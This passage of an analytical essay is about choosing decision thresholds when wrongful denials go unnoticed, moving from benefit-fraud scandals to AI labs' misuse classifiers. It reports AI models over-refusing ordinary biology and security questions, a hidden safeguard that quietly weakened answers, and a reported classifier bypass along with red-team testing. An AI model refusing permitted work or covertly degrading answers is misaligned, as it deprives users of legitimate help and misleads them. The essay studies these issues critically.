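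A little arithmetic puts this next to the drug regulator's problem. Suppose an official believes that a case is legitimate with probability *q*, and fears blame only for errors that come to light. A wrongful denial comes to light with probability *c*, and a miss with probability *d*. Refusing then carries an expected blame of *q* × *c*, and approving carries (1 − *q*) × *d*, so the official approves if

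*q* > *d* / (*c* + *d*)

If *d* is 0.9 and *c* is 0.1, roughly as Schmidt described, the official approves only when more than 90% sure. If the values are reversed, as in Prendergast's model, that threshold falls to 10%. The formula does not include how much harm each error does.

I think Prendergast's model is right about the cases it covers, which have to meet two conditions. The customer must know that she was refused and that she qualified, and a wrong approval must not hurt a third person, because that person would complain too. Card payments don't meet the second condition, since the owner of a stolen card will dispute the charge. Benefits seem to meet it, because the loss from an overpayment is spread over all taxpayers.

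However, the superiors in the model know that complaints come from only one side, so it can be sensible for them to discount even legitimate complaints and to decide slowly. An agency that reasons this way will receive many complaints and still learn little about its wrongful denials. Something like this happened in three of the best-known failures of automated benefit checks.

### Three scandals

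In each of these cases a government agency accused people of having taken money they weren't due, and demanded it back.

| System | Began | Wrongly accused | Who exposed it | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiDAS, Michigan | October 2013 | About 40,000 people | Claimants and their lawyers, then the state auditor | 18 months to a federal lawsuit, over 3 years to the agency's admission |
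| Robodebt, Australia | July 2015 (pilot), September 2016 (nationwide) | About 433,000 people | Benefit recipients, reporters, legal aid lawyers | About 18 months to the headlines, over 4 years to the government's concession |
| Childcare benefits, Netherlands | 2013 | About 26,000 parents, by the estimate current in early 2021 | A lawyer, the national ombudsman, two members of parliament, reporters | 4 years to the ombudsman's report, over 7 to the government's resignation |

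MiDAS was the computer system of Michigan's unemployment insurance agency. When a claimant's records disagreed with an employer's, it sent the claimant a questionnaire, often to an online account the person had stopped using after finding work. If no answer came within about ten days, it recorded fraud. The agency then demanded the money back with a penalty of up to four times the amount, and could take it from wages and tax refunds. When the agency later reviewed 22,427 cases that MiDAS had decided alone, it found no fraud in 93% of them, which is the wrong-denial share for those cases. Claimants sued in state court in 2015, and Michigan settled for $20 million in 2022.

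Robodebt compared the income people had reported to the Australian benefits agency with their tax records. The tax records showed annual income, so the system divided it evenly over 26 fortnights. Someone who earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year and then lived on benefits for the rest had earned A$13,000, which the system counted as A$500 in every fortnight. This made it look as if she had hidden income while claiming, and she had to prove otherwise. In 2021 a federal judge put the unlawful debts at A$1.76 billion or more, raised against 433,000 people. Some of them may really have owed something, but the government had no lawful basis for the amounts.

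The Dutch tax office stopped childcare benefits for parents it suspected of fraud and demanded back everything it had paid them, often tens of thousands of euros. It sometimes did this over a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution. The office chose whom to check partly by using a model that ranked applications by risk and treated foreign nationality as a warning sign. The cabinet resigned over the affair in January 2021, and the government later recognised many more victims than first estimated.

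The Dutch case also began with missed fraud. In April 2013 television reporters revealed that gangs had brought people from Bulgaria to register briefly in the Netherlands and collect benefits. Parliament demanded tougher checks within weeks. The harm from those checks took four years to reach an ombudsman's report, although the same tax office handled both kinds of case. Prendergast's prediction probably failed here because, although nobody in particular loses when a benefit goes to the wrong person, fraud as a topic angers many people, and ministers answer to them.

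### Why these came out

All three agencies sent people a bill. An applicant who gets nothing may assume she didn't qualify, but a worker who opens a demand for A$3,000 knows that something happened, when it happened and who did it. Michigan is a partial exception, since many people there first heard of the accusation when the state took their tax refund, but losing the refund still alerted them.

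The accused could also prove their innocence with old payslips, or with bank statements that showed what they had paid for childcare. A heart patient in 1970 had no comparable evidence that an unapproved drug would have helped.

Proof in a single case would not have been enough, since an agency can correct one mistake and carry on. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the Australian tribunal that hears benefit appeals, ruled repeatedly that averaging income could not establish a debt. The government didn't appeal, the tribunal does not publish decisions at that level, and Robodebt ran for another two years. People who could see many cases together exposed the problem. In the Netherlands it was a lawyer, Eva González Pérez, whose husband ran a childcare agency that hundreds of the accused families used. In Australia recipients compared letters online under the slogan "Not My Debt". This was easy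 because the agency was sending about 20,000 letters a week. The pilot had run for a year with little notice, but the nationwide system was in the newspapers about three months after it started.

Finally, counting the errors took an outsider with the power to make the agency open its files. Newspapers could report on a few dozen families, but the totals in the table came from court cases and official reviews. This doesn't have to take years, as an auditor reported within months on the British child benefit check, where families also got a letter and could easily prove their case.

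Most wrongful denials by screening systems meet few of these conditions. When Anna's payment for a pair of boots is declined, she gets no letter or explanation, and she can buy the boots elsewhere. The sum is too small to justify hiring a lawyer, and she will never meet the other shoppers whom the same rule turned away. The scandals are also a poor guide to how often agencies make such mistakes, because a system that made the same errors with smaller sums, or with people who had thrown away their payslips, might never have ended up in court.

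## Choosing a threshold when one cost goes unseen

An operator that seldom hears about its wrongful denials still has to set a threshold. Decision theory has a simple rule for setting one, which can also be used to calculate how far the threshold drops when the operator doesn't count some of the harm from those denials.

### The cost rule

Let *p* be the probability that a case is harmful, c_FN the cost of a miss and c_FP the cost of a wrongful denial. Letting the case through has an expected cost of *p* × c_FN, and holding it back has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × c_FP. Holding it back is better when

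*p* × c_FN > (1 − *p*) × c_FP

which rearranges to

*p* > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

The right-hand side is the best threshold, which is 50% if the two errors are equally bad. If a miss is 20 times as bad as a wrongful denial, the threshold is 1/21, or 4.8%, so the system should hold back even a case that is 95% likely to be legitimate.

Computer scientists usually credit this rule to Charles Elkan. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the example of a card issuer that earns 2% on a good payment and loses the whole amount on a fraudulent one. The issuer values stopping a fraud at $20, because that may prevent further fraud, and counts a customer's annoyance at a refusal as a $20 loss. On a $100 payment, a wrongful denial then costs $22 and a missed fraud costs $120, so the issuer should deny the payment if the probability of fraud is above 15.5%. On a $2,000 payment,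 the threshold is 2.9%. If Anna's $100 payment for boots looks 10% likely to be fraud, it should go through, but an equally suspicious $2,000 laptop order should not.

The $20 for annoyance is made up, and researchers still have to invent such figures. Zeimarani, Khatib and colleagues (2026) simulate fraud on Pix, Brazil's instant-payment system, in *PixSim*. They take the frequency and average size of frauds from central bank records but have to assume the harm of wrongly blocking a transfer, which they put at 50 reais plus 2% of the amount.

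The rule also needs a real probability, not just a score that ranks cases, as *To do or not to do* (2021) points out. Because fraud is rare, engineers often train a model on equal numbers of fraudulent and legitimate payments, which inflates its scores. Elkan worked out the correction. If one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, a score of 99% from such a model means a 9% chance of fraud, and the 4.8% threshold corresponds to a score of 98%. An operator that applied a 4.8% cut-off to the uncorrected scores would stop payments with a 1 in 20,000 chance of being fraudulent.

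Instead of using the formula, some engineers try many thresholds on past cases and keep the one with the lowest total cost. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) calls this method thresholding. It works if the recorded outcomes are right. But if the records count every blocked payment as fraud, loosening the threshold will never appear to lower the total cost.

### Feeling a tenth of the cost

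Now suppose that the decision-maker feels only a fraction *v* of the cost of wrongful denials. The threshold becomes

*v* × c_FP / (*v* × c_FP + c_FN)

For example, with made-up numbers, if a miss is 20 times as bad as a wrongful denial and *v* is one tenth, the threshold falls from 4.8% to 0.5%. Among cases right at the new threshold, the system blocks 200 legitimate ones for each harmful one, compared with 20 at the old threshold. Since a miss is only as bad as 20 wrongful denials, blocking these cases does ten times as much harm as it prevents.

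The total effect depends on how well the scores separate the two groups. With the million requests and the bell curves from the first section, and with costs in units of one wrongful denial, it looks like this:

| | Full cost felt (threshold 4.8%) | One tenth felt (threshold 0.5%) |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests blocked | 1,485 | 8,401 |
| Misses | 158 | 57 |
| Total cost | 4,645 | 9,541 |
| Cost the operator feels | 3,309 | 1,980 |

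The stricter threshold doubles the real cost but cuts the cost the operator sees by 40%, so an honest and careful operator would adopt it and believe it was an improvement.

The blame-avoiding official in the previous section follows the same rule, treating the two errors as equally bad but weighting each by its chance of being discovered. If those chances are 0.1 and 0.9, *v* is one ninth.

*v* may be low because the operator doesn't know about the wrongful denials, or because it knows about them but doesn't bear the harm they cause. A shop that refuses Anna loses the profit on a pair of boots, but it doesn't lose the hour she spends on the phone to her bank. Better measurement helps mainly with the first cause.

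Some operators do feel the effects of wrongful denials. Bursztein (2018), in *How to handle mistakes while using AI to block attacks*, explains that Gmail's spam filter sends only 0.05% of good emails to the spam folder and in exchange lets 0.1% of spam into the inbox. Users hate to lose an important email but can delete spam in a second or two. For account recovery requests, Bursztein recommends the opposite balance, because letting a hacker in is much worse than turning the owner away. The owner will certainly notice the refusal, so this strictness doesn't come from wrongful denials going unseen.

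Anyone judging a threshold can also use the rule in reverse. A threshold of *t* makes sense only if a miss is (1 − *t*)/*t* times as bad as a wrongful denial. The looser, original and stricter settings in the first section imply ratios of about 12, 260 and 3,900. An operator may not know the right ratio, but it can usually judge whether one as high as 3,900 is absurd.

### When a miss could be a catastrophe

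For some systems, 3,900 can be reasonable. If one miss could contribute to an epidemic, a very low threshold can be right even when the operator counts every wrongful denial in full.

In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) estimated the added harm from lone attackers. He assumed that AI would enable another 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and would also help attackers plan. He estimated that without safeguards, the yearly chance of an epidemic from such an attack would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, adding about 12,000 expected deaths a year, which he valued at roughly $100 billion.

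Setting a threshold from there takes more assumptions, which are only for scale. Suppose 100,000 dangerous requests a year account for all of that harm, and a wrongful refusal costs somebody $10. Each miss then costs $1 million, so the system should block any request with more than about a one in 100,000 chance of being dangerous. Blocking would be correct even though nearly all the blocked requests would be harmless. Anthropic's safety margin for biology questions relies on this kind of argument.

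So a strict threshold does not prove that the operator is ignoring wrongful denials. A critic has to show either that the operator never put a cost on them or that it set the threshold lower than its own costs imply.

Critics can fairly object that the catastrophic cost is a guess. Righetti's 90% range for expected deaths with AI help runs from 1,200 to 305,000 a year. When the threshold is this low, it is almost inversely proportional to the cost of a miss, so a range that wide would move it by a factor of about 250.

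Experts have been wrong in both directions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models* surveyed 46 experts. The median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. Most expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025.

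Forecasters next overestimated how much AI would help novices in the laboratory. In a trial with 153 novices, 5.2% of those with AI models completed three core laboratory tasks, against 6.6% of those with only the internet, a difference that was not statistically significant. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, had asked 77 forecasters to predict these figures, and the median guesses were 27% and 12%. The middle half of the forecasters' estimates of the probability of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 ran from 0.005% to 1%. After seeing the trial results, they lowered their median estimate of that probability only from 0.3% to 0.2%. The trial used models from the summer of 2025, and newer ones are much more capable.

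A guess can still be a good reason to be strict, because the rule uses the average harm of a miss. If there is a 10% chance that a miss is as bad as 10,000 wrongful denials and a 90% chance that it is as bad as 20, the average is about 1,000 wrongful denials and the threshold is 0.1%. But anyone can justify a stricter threshold this way by imagining a worse disaster. Wrongful denials can also have unlikely but terrible outcomes, such as a refused question that delays a vaccine, and an operator that counts remote disasters from misses should count these too.

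The reasoning also assumes that a high score means real danger. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026), which tests AI agents on biology tasks, found that refusals depended more on a request's wording than on its biology. An agent might refuse a routine task that contained a flagged keyword and overlook a hazard hidden in a protein structure file. If a screen works like that, lowering its threshold mostly adds refusals and does little to improve safety.

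Another objection is that blocking helps only if the person can't get the same thing elsewhere. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) applies this idea, known as marginal risk, to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. It treats the added risk of releasing one as minimal if the same abilities are already cheap and easy to find elsewhere.

Open-weight models are close behind the best closed ones. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), OpenAI's open model scored 1.2 percentage points below its closed one on a test of practical biology knowledge in August 2025. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts the general lag at several months. People can also remove an open model's safeguards fairly easily, as *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains.

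But honest users can also go elsewhere, which makes a wrongful denial less harmful. bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) describes a question about using saponin, a compound that breaks open human cells, to prepare patient samples for genetic testing. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. An open-weight DeepSeek model answered in three and a half minutes for five cents, and the molecular biologist who wrote the question gave the answer 85%. This was one question with one grader, but the refusal did the researchers very little harm and would not have stopped an attacker.

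If the same share of attackers and honest users find an alternative, both costs shrink by the same proportion and the threshold stays the same, although screening matters less overall. The objection supports a looser threshold only if attackers are better at finding alternatives. Suppose 90% of attackers find one but only half of honest users do, perhaps because they don't think the question is worth the trouble. A miss that was 20 times as costly as a wrongful denial is then only four times as costly, and the threshold rises from 4.8% to 20%.

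If an AI company leads by a few months, blocking a dangerous ability delays its spread by about that long. The delay can help a lot if others use the time. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts expected the yearly risk to reach 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza. They expected it to fall back to 0.4% if the best models had to be closed and well guarded and companies selling synthetic DNA had to screen their orders. A company can't provide all of these safeguards alone, so it should reconsider a strict threshold whenever an open-weight model catches up.

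### Capping one error

Because the costs are so hard to estimate, many operators limit one error rate instead. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, recommend this for software that detects AI-written text, where a false positive may mean accusing an honest student of cheating. The user sets a policy cap, the highest false positive rate they will accept, and then adjusts each detector's threshold until it meets the cap. This makes detectors with different scoring scales comparable, and the user doesn't need to know how they work.

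They tested four detectors on 1,992 human passages and the same number from each of four AI models. The human passages dated from before 2020, so the researchers knew no AI had written them. The best argument for a cap on false positives is that nobody can tell whether a system meets it without collecting some cases known to be legitimate, so the operator has to look at the error it would otherwise miss.

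| Detector | AI passages missed, 0.5% cap | AI passages missed, 1% cap |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.1–0.4% | 0.05–0.3% |
| OriginalityAI | 0.8–23% | 0.4–14% |
| GPTZero | 100% | 0.2–3% |

The ranges cover the four AI models. GPTZero missed everything under the stricter cap, apparently because about 0.7% of human passages got its highest scores, so it could stay under 0.5% only by flagging nothing. A small change in the cap can therefore stop a detector from flagging anything.

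Jabarian and Imas suggest capping the false positive rate at 0.5% to 1%, but any cap implies a judgement about how to weigh false accusations against missed cheating, and that judgement changes with the base rate. If half of the essays in a class are AI-written, a detector with a 1% false positive rate accuses about one honest student for every hundred cheats. If only one essay in 1,000 is AI-written, it accuses about ten honest students for every cheat. A teacher who accepts the first outcome may well reject the second under the same cap.

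A cap on flagged cases also has to apply to the final decision rather than to each detector, because flags from several detectors add up. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (2026), which tests fraud detection for AI agents that spend money, calculates that seven detectors, each allowed to flag 10% of cases, together send 47% to review.

A cap on misses is more dangerous, because it puts no limit on wrongful denials, which go unseen. In the bell-curve example, raising the target from catching 99% of harmful requests to 99.9% prevents nine misses but blocks another 139,000 harmless requests. A financial penalty for letting bad cases through, like the one American states face over payment errors in food aid (SNAP), can also lead to more wrongful denials.

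### Letting the reviewers' time decide

When people check the flagged cases, the size of the team often sets the threshold. If inspectors can check 1% of payments, the operator flags the 1% with the highest scores. *Tradeoffs in Streaming Binary Classification under Limited Inspection Resources* (2021) shows that, among fixed thresholds, this one catches the most fraud for a given capacity. The formula for this threshold does not include the costs of the two errors.

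The case for this is practical, since an unread flag protects nobody and a small team can't bother very many innocent people. But the number of flags varies a lot from day to day. In one of the data sets in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026), an average of 46% of events needed review, yet a team able to handle 50% would have been overloaded in 41% of the periods. *Deep Q-Network-based Adaptive Alert Threshold Selection Policy for Payment Fraud Systems* (2020) reports that when retail banks have too many alerts to review, they drop the excess, including some about real fraud.

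When a review team is overloaded, who suffers depends on what happens to the cases it doesn't reach. Under Brazil's rules, a bank may hold a suspicious Pix transfer for 30 minutes by day or 60 at night, after which the payment goes through. In the simulation by Zeimarani and colleagues, 52% of held payments under one rule timed out before an analyst got to them. Scheduling the same number of working hours to match when alerts arrive cut this to 2%. HMRC's child benefit check had the opposite default, and families went without the money while staff worked through the queue.

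A fixed number of investigations can also stay in place after the reason for it is gone. From 2017 the city of Rotterdam used a model to rank welfare recipients by their risk of fraud, and investigated about 1,000 of the highest-ranked each year. Some had to let investigators into their homes to look through the laundry and count toothbrushes. Braun, Constantaras and colleagues found in *Suspicion Machines Methodology* that, by the city's own evaluation, the model was only 50% better than picking people at random.

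Suppose 10% of recipients had a problem with their claim. In 1,000 investigations, random selection would find 100 problems and the model 150, leaving 850 people investigated for nothing. If honesty improved and the share fell to 5%, the same 1,000 investigations would include 925 people investigated for nothing. According to the Dutch Algorithm Register's *Re-examining benefit recipients*, Rotterdam did set the number of investigations afresh each year, and it stopped using the model in early 2022 because it couldn't rule out bias.

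The team's capacity works better as a limit on how many cases to flag than as a target. The operator can work out the threshold from the costs first and, if few cases pass it, flag fewer than the team could handle. If many more pass than the team can handle, hiring may be worthwhile. *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (2025), on programmes that look for people in need, shows that extra capacity can be worth more than a better model.

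### Tightening after an incident

Many organisations have no explicit method for choosing a threshold and simply block more when something goes wrong. This can be sensible, because a bad miss may reveal a new kind of attack that others will copy within days, or show that the threshold was too lax all along, as the Baby P case perhaps did.

However, a single miss is often uninformative. The system in the first section lets through 50 harmful requests in every million by design, so the operator learns nothing about its error rate when one of them is reported in the newspapers. A rise in the count from 50 to 80 would probably mean that something had changed.

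The bigger problem is that the adjustments go only one way, because wrongful denials seldom cause incidents. If an operator starts at the correct threshold of 4.8% and lowers it by a fifth after each embarrassing miss, the threshold is 0.5% after ten misses. That is the same threshold the operator would have chosen by ignoring nine tenths of the cost of wrongful denials from the start. The operator can get there through modest steps without anyone deciding that legitimate users matter less.

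Setting an end date on each tightening of the threshold would help. After a month, say, the old threshold would return unless someone argued for keeping the new one. That person could easily list the attacks since the change, but would also have to estimate how many legitimate people the new threshold had turned away.

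## How AI labs set their misuse classifiers

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic tightened the safeguards on its model Claude Fable 5, then loosened them twice, publishing its reasons each time. It responded more quickly to a reported bypass than to wrongful denials. The model went offline for nearly three weeks after a report of a single bypass, while students and patients with ordinary biology questions waited two months for a better classifier.

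### How a classifier stops a model

A misuse classifier works alongside the main model and can cut off its answer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, released in September, describes a two-stage cybersecurity classifier. First, a probe checks all traffic by reading the main model's activations, the numbers the model computes while it processes a conversation, and flags whatever seems to concern cybersecurity. A separate AI model then reads the flagged conversations, and the system combines the two verdicts to decide whether to block.

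Using two stages can greatly reduce wrongful blocks. Suppose, hypothetically, that the probe sends the second model 99% of harmful requests and 5% of harmless ones, and that the second model blocks 96% of the harmful requests it receives and 2% of the harmless ones. Together they block 95% of harmful requests and 0.1% of harmless ones. The second model can't block harmful requests that the probe misses, so engineers have to set the probe to flag too many requests.

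Anthropic trains its classifier on examples. For cybersecurity, the company began with a collection of forbidden exchanges and kept adding attacks that its automated testers generated. For biology, it uses written rules about what to allow and block, which it calls a constitution. After Fable 5's launch, the company rewrote these rules to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted experts on the changes, and retrained the classifier.

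When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, Anthropic's website and apps pass it to the latest Claude Opus model and notify the user, according to the *System Card* (2026). Software that calls the model through Anthropic's programming interface gets an error with a reason, unless its developers have arranged a fallback. So if the same question is blocked for both, a patient using the app gets a somewhat weaker answer, but a clinic's software may get none.

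Fallback also lowers the threshold a lab should set. The earlier threshold of 4.8% assumed that a miss is 20 times as bad as an outright refusal. If the weaker model's answer is four fifths as valuable as the lost one, a wrongful block does only a fifth as much harm, and the threshold falls to 1%. A lab with a good second model therefore has reason to block more than a lab that simply refuses, at least for the users who receive the second answer.

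### The launch in June

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. A small group of organisations that defend important software received the same underlying model, named Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards. For everyone else, classifiers redirected three kinds of request to Claude Opus 4.8: offensive cybersecurity, most of biology and chemistry, and suspected distillation, which means collecting a model's answers to train a competitor. The cybersecurity classifier covered the steps around an attack, such as reconnaissance, as well as the attack itself (The Hacker News, 2026).

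In the launch announcement, Anthropic said it no longer trusted its older approach of blocking a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, because it worried about well-funded groups doing dangerous research and its models had become more useful in real laboratories. In one test, Mythos-class models did better than specialised models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the shell of a virus used in gene therapy, although nobody had trained them for the task. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

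Harmful and useful biology are also hard to tell apart. Anthropic gave the example of captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed from the toxic parts of snake venom. Someone asking about venom that makes blood pressure crash could be working on a medicine or a poison.

The company's best argument for the broad classifier was that building a precise one would have delayed Fable 5 by weeks or months. A biologist whose questions went to Opus 4.8 was no worse off than the day before, and programmers and writers gained a better model. But this argument weakens as other people come to rely on the new model and biologists fall behind. It also takes the early launch for granted. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, noted that the release came just over a week after the company had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public, so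 it may have had commercial reasons to hurry.

Anthropic said that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. That figure includes both rightful and wrongful blocks, so it is neither a false positive rate nor a wrong-denial share. It also counts sessions, while the rates for Anthropic's earlier constitutional classifiers, 0.38% and then 0.05%, are shares of traffic. If every session had 20 requests and the flags were spread evenly, those rates would affect about 7% and 1% of sessions. In practice, one person's project can set off the classifier repeatedly, so flags bunch together and the real shares would be lower. The earlier classifiers also covered a much narrower range of topics. Nobody can tell from these numbers whether Fable 5's classifiers were more or less accurate than their predecessors.

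The average is also a poor measure of how often the classifier blocks biologists. If 4% of sessions concerned biology and the classifier blocked every one, the average could still be under 5%.

Complaints came quickly. According to Silicon Canals, reporters at The Verge and Business Insider found that the system sent "What are mitochondria" to the weaker model, along with questions about mRNA vaccines and the basics of cancer. The classifier also flagged sessions in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in which a researcher at the Gates Foundation's Institute for Disease Modeling had typed only "Hello", though it may have reacted to the project's files or stored memory. Rob T. Lee, chief of research at the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, told CSO that the system rerouted his routine incident response and forensics work. Andrej Karpathy, who had just joined Anthropic, publicly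 called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

These wrongful blocks were visible. Users saw a notice each time, many knew enough to judge their question harmless, and some had large audiences.

### Weakened answers without a notice

Under the hidden restriction on help with developing advanced AI models, the system would alter a flagged prompt, steer the model's internal activations or apply a small adjustment to the model itself, rather than send the request to another model. Anthropic disclosed this in Fable 5's system card, a 319-page safety document, and Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, quoted the passage. Anthropic wanted to avoid speeding up other developers who might lack adequate safeguards.

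The company estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations each sent an average number of requests, at least 30% of their requests would have received weakened answers. They probably sent more than average, which would lower the share.

Critics objected within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the approach "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology, said it strengthened the view that AI safety was a cover for monopoly. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI argued that Anthropic would keep using its best model for AI research while hampering others, which would still advance the frontier and concentrate power. The commentary *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* accepts that Anthropic had legitimate reasons not to help competitors build frontier models, but treats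 the secrecy as a serious mistake.

Within two days, Anthropic agreed to make the safeguard visible. In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced, the company explained that users can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. An invisible one can be narrower, with very few false positives, and was quicker to release. The trade-off is real, since telling people about a block also shows attackers where the boundary lies. But users cannot complain about a block they cannot see, so readers would have had to take Anthropic's word for the "very few false positives". From that week, users could see when flagged requests were sent to Opus 4.8, and the API was to return a reason. The restriction itself stayed, though Willison would have preferred its removal.

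The critics learned about the safeguard from Anthropic's own document. None of the reactions Goldman collected came from someone who had noticed a suspiciously poor answer.

OpenAI had faced a milder form of the problem in February 2026. When its systems flagged a request to Codex, its coding tool, as a cybersecurity risk, they sent the request to GPT-5.2, an older and less capable model. Some developers were not told about the switch because not all of OpenAI's products displayed a notice yet. OpenAI was not deliberately weakening answers, but a developer who saw no notice was in the same position as an Anthropic customer who received a weakened answer, and would most likely have concluded that the new model was overrated.

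### The order of 12 June

Three days after the launch, the US government applied export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, barring foreign nationals inside or outside the country from using them. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to get Fable 5 to do some security work that its classifiers should have blocked. Anthropic tested other models on the same tasks and found that several less capable ones, including a Chinese open-weight model, could do them too. It called the work routine defence and said the bypass had only let through probably harmless requests that were blocked as a safety margin, though it had an interest in describing the bypass as minor. Anthropic also reported that researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards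 and Innovation had tested its old and new safeguards and thought both extremely strong.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back on 1 July with a new classifier. Anthropic reported that the classifier blocked the technique in over 99% of cases, but did not say how much more often it would stop harmless coding work.

By its own account, then, Anthropic made programmers' work harder in order to block something that gave attackers nothing new. That can still be rational, because a miss could get the model banned again. Suppose a miss harms the company ten times as much as it harms the public. The cost rule then gives the same threshold as it would for an operator that bears only a tenth of the harm from wrongful denials. Giving too much weight to misses therefore affects users in the same way as giving too little weight to their losses.

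The suspension was itself a denial, since it shut out every legitimate user for 19 days. Nobody overlooked it, because it affected all customers at once, on a known date and under a government order.

### Which blocks count as mistakes

Anthropic published a list of what its cybersecurity classifiers should and should not block. The list determines which blocks the company regards as errors.

| Category | Example | What Fable 5 did | Does Anthropic regard a block as a mistake? |
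|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Writing ransomware | Blocked | No |
| High-risk dual use | Testing a client's defences by breaking in, with permission | Blocked | No |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems | Allowed many requests, blocked a large fraction | Accepted as the price of the safety margin |
| Benign use | Debugging, fixing known flaws | Usually allowed | Yes |

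A security consultant with a signed contract does legitimate work that falls in the second row, so blocking her request is a false positive. Anthropic does not treat it as one, because the classifier did what its designers intended. The company would prefer to let her through but can't distinguish her from an attacker.

The same gap exists in biology, where Anthropic defines a false positive as the classifier firing on material outside its scope. That scope includes virology, toxicology and molecular design, so the false positive rate could fall to zero while the classifier still blocked every vaccine researcher. Readers comparing figures from different labs need to know whether each lab counts blocked legitimate professionals as false positives, because that choice can affect the figures more than any difference between the classifiers.

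### Loosening in August and September

The update that cut biology fallbacks by about 85% came on 7 August. Anthropic said the new classifier would still generally catch harmful requests and dual-use professional research. If so, about 85% of the biology fallbacks at launch were triggered by requests the company was later willing to answer. That would be a minimum for the share of the launch classifier's biology denials that were wrong, which is otherwise hard to measure.

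The inference depends on what the 85% measures. In September, Anthropic described the improvement as 85% fewer blocks on harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. That would mean the false positive rate for these requests fell to about a seventh of its old value, but it wouldn't show what share of blocks were wrong. The first reading would give that share, but it isn't clear from Anthropic's two descriptions which reading is right.

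Professional biologists gained little. As Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reported, virology and toxicology stayed blocked.

Anthropic next changed its cybersecurity classifier. When it released Fable 5.1 on 1 September, it told users of Claude Code to expect about 60% fewer interventions per session. *Made with Fable 5.1* also describes this as 60% fewer false positives, but only part of the drop came from a more accurate classifier. The rest came from a new rule that lets Fable 5.1 look for vulnerabilities in source code, though not write programs that exploit them. Searching for vulnerabilities in compiled programs without the source code is still blocked, because attackers do this more often than defenders do.

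Customers had been pressing for this. Joseph Perla, whose company routes requests between AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. Losing customers gives a lab one reason to reduce wrongful blocks, but only when the people blocked notice and can switch to another provider.

Anthropic did measure some wrongful blocks before this release. It sampled cybersecurity conversations that users had held with two older models, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, and had an AI grader pick out the purely defensive ones. Then it checked how many of these each set of classifiers would block. Fable 5.1's classifiers blocked significantly fewer than Fable 5's but more than those of the less capable Claude Opus 5. The method avoids the gap in an operator's own records, because the test conversations come from another system and the grader judges them separately.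 But the result depends on the grader's accuracy, and the grader may make the same mistakes as the classifiers about what counts as defensive work.

The same document reports that, in one test of harmless but sensitive questions, Fable 5.1 refused none through the API and 0.34% on Claude's website. Anthropic ran this test without the extra safeguards it uses in production, so the figures include refusals by the model itself but not blocks by the classifiers.

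The company kept a wider safety margin on Fable 5.1 than on Opus 5 because the newer model is better at hacking. If each new model is more dangerous than the last, the margin will tend to widen with every release, and the classifier will have to improve to keep the number of wrongful blocks from rising.

### Reporting a bypass and reporting a block

Anthropic has built much more extensive systems for learning about bypasses than about wrongful blocks. The table lists the ones its publications on Fable 5 and 5.1 describe.

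| | Bypasses | Wrongful blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Where to report | A dedicated programme on HackerOne, a site where researchers submit security flaws | A general e-mail address for feedback on the safeguards |
| How to rank reports | Severity scale with five levels | No scale |
| Who watches | A team monitoring the main channels day and night | No dedicated team |
| Outside checks | Contracted testers | Experts who commented on the biology rules |
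| Measurement | Automated attacks and attack success rates | AI-graded samples of conversations |

The severity scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Staff score a bypass on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little work it takes to use and how easily others could find it. The total score sets the level, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Staff may raise the level afterwards but may not lower it.

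A bypass that adds nothing beyond existing tools scores CJS-0, or informational. The June bypass would probably have received that score, since Anthropic found that weaker models could do the same things. If the government had accepted the scale at the time, users might have avoided the shutdown.

Outside testers also concentrate on misuse that the classifiers miss. For Fable 5.1, Trajectory Labs spent roughly 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests looking for ways past the cybersecurity safeguards, and 10a Labs sent more than 6,700 prompts. Anthropic reports no similar contract to have nurses, students or network administrators test how often the classifiers block their legitimate requests.

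Some of the difference makes sense. An attacker who finds a bypass will keep quiet about it, so the company has to look for bypasses and reward people who report them. A critical bypass could also do serious harm within hours. Wrongly blocked users will complain without a reward, but these complaints come mostly from people who can tell that the block was a mistake. A nurse who gets a notice about biology safeguards may assume that her question was dangerous.

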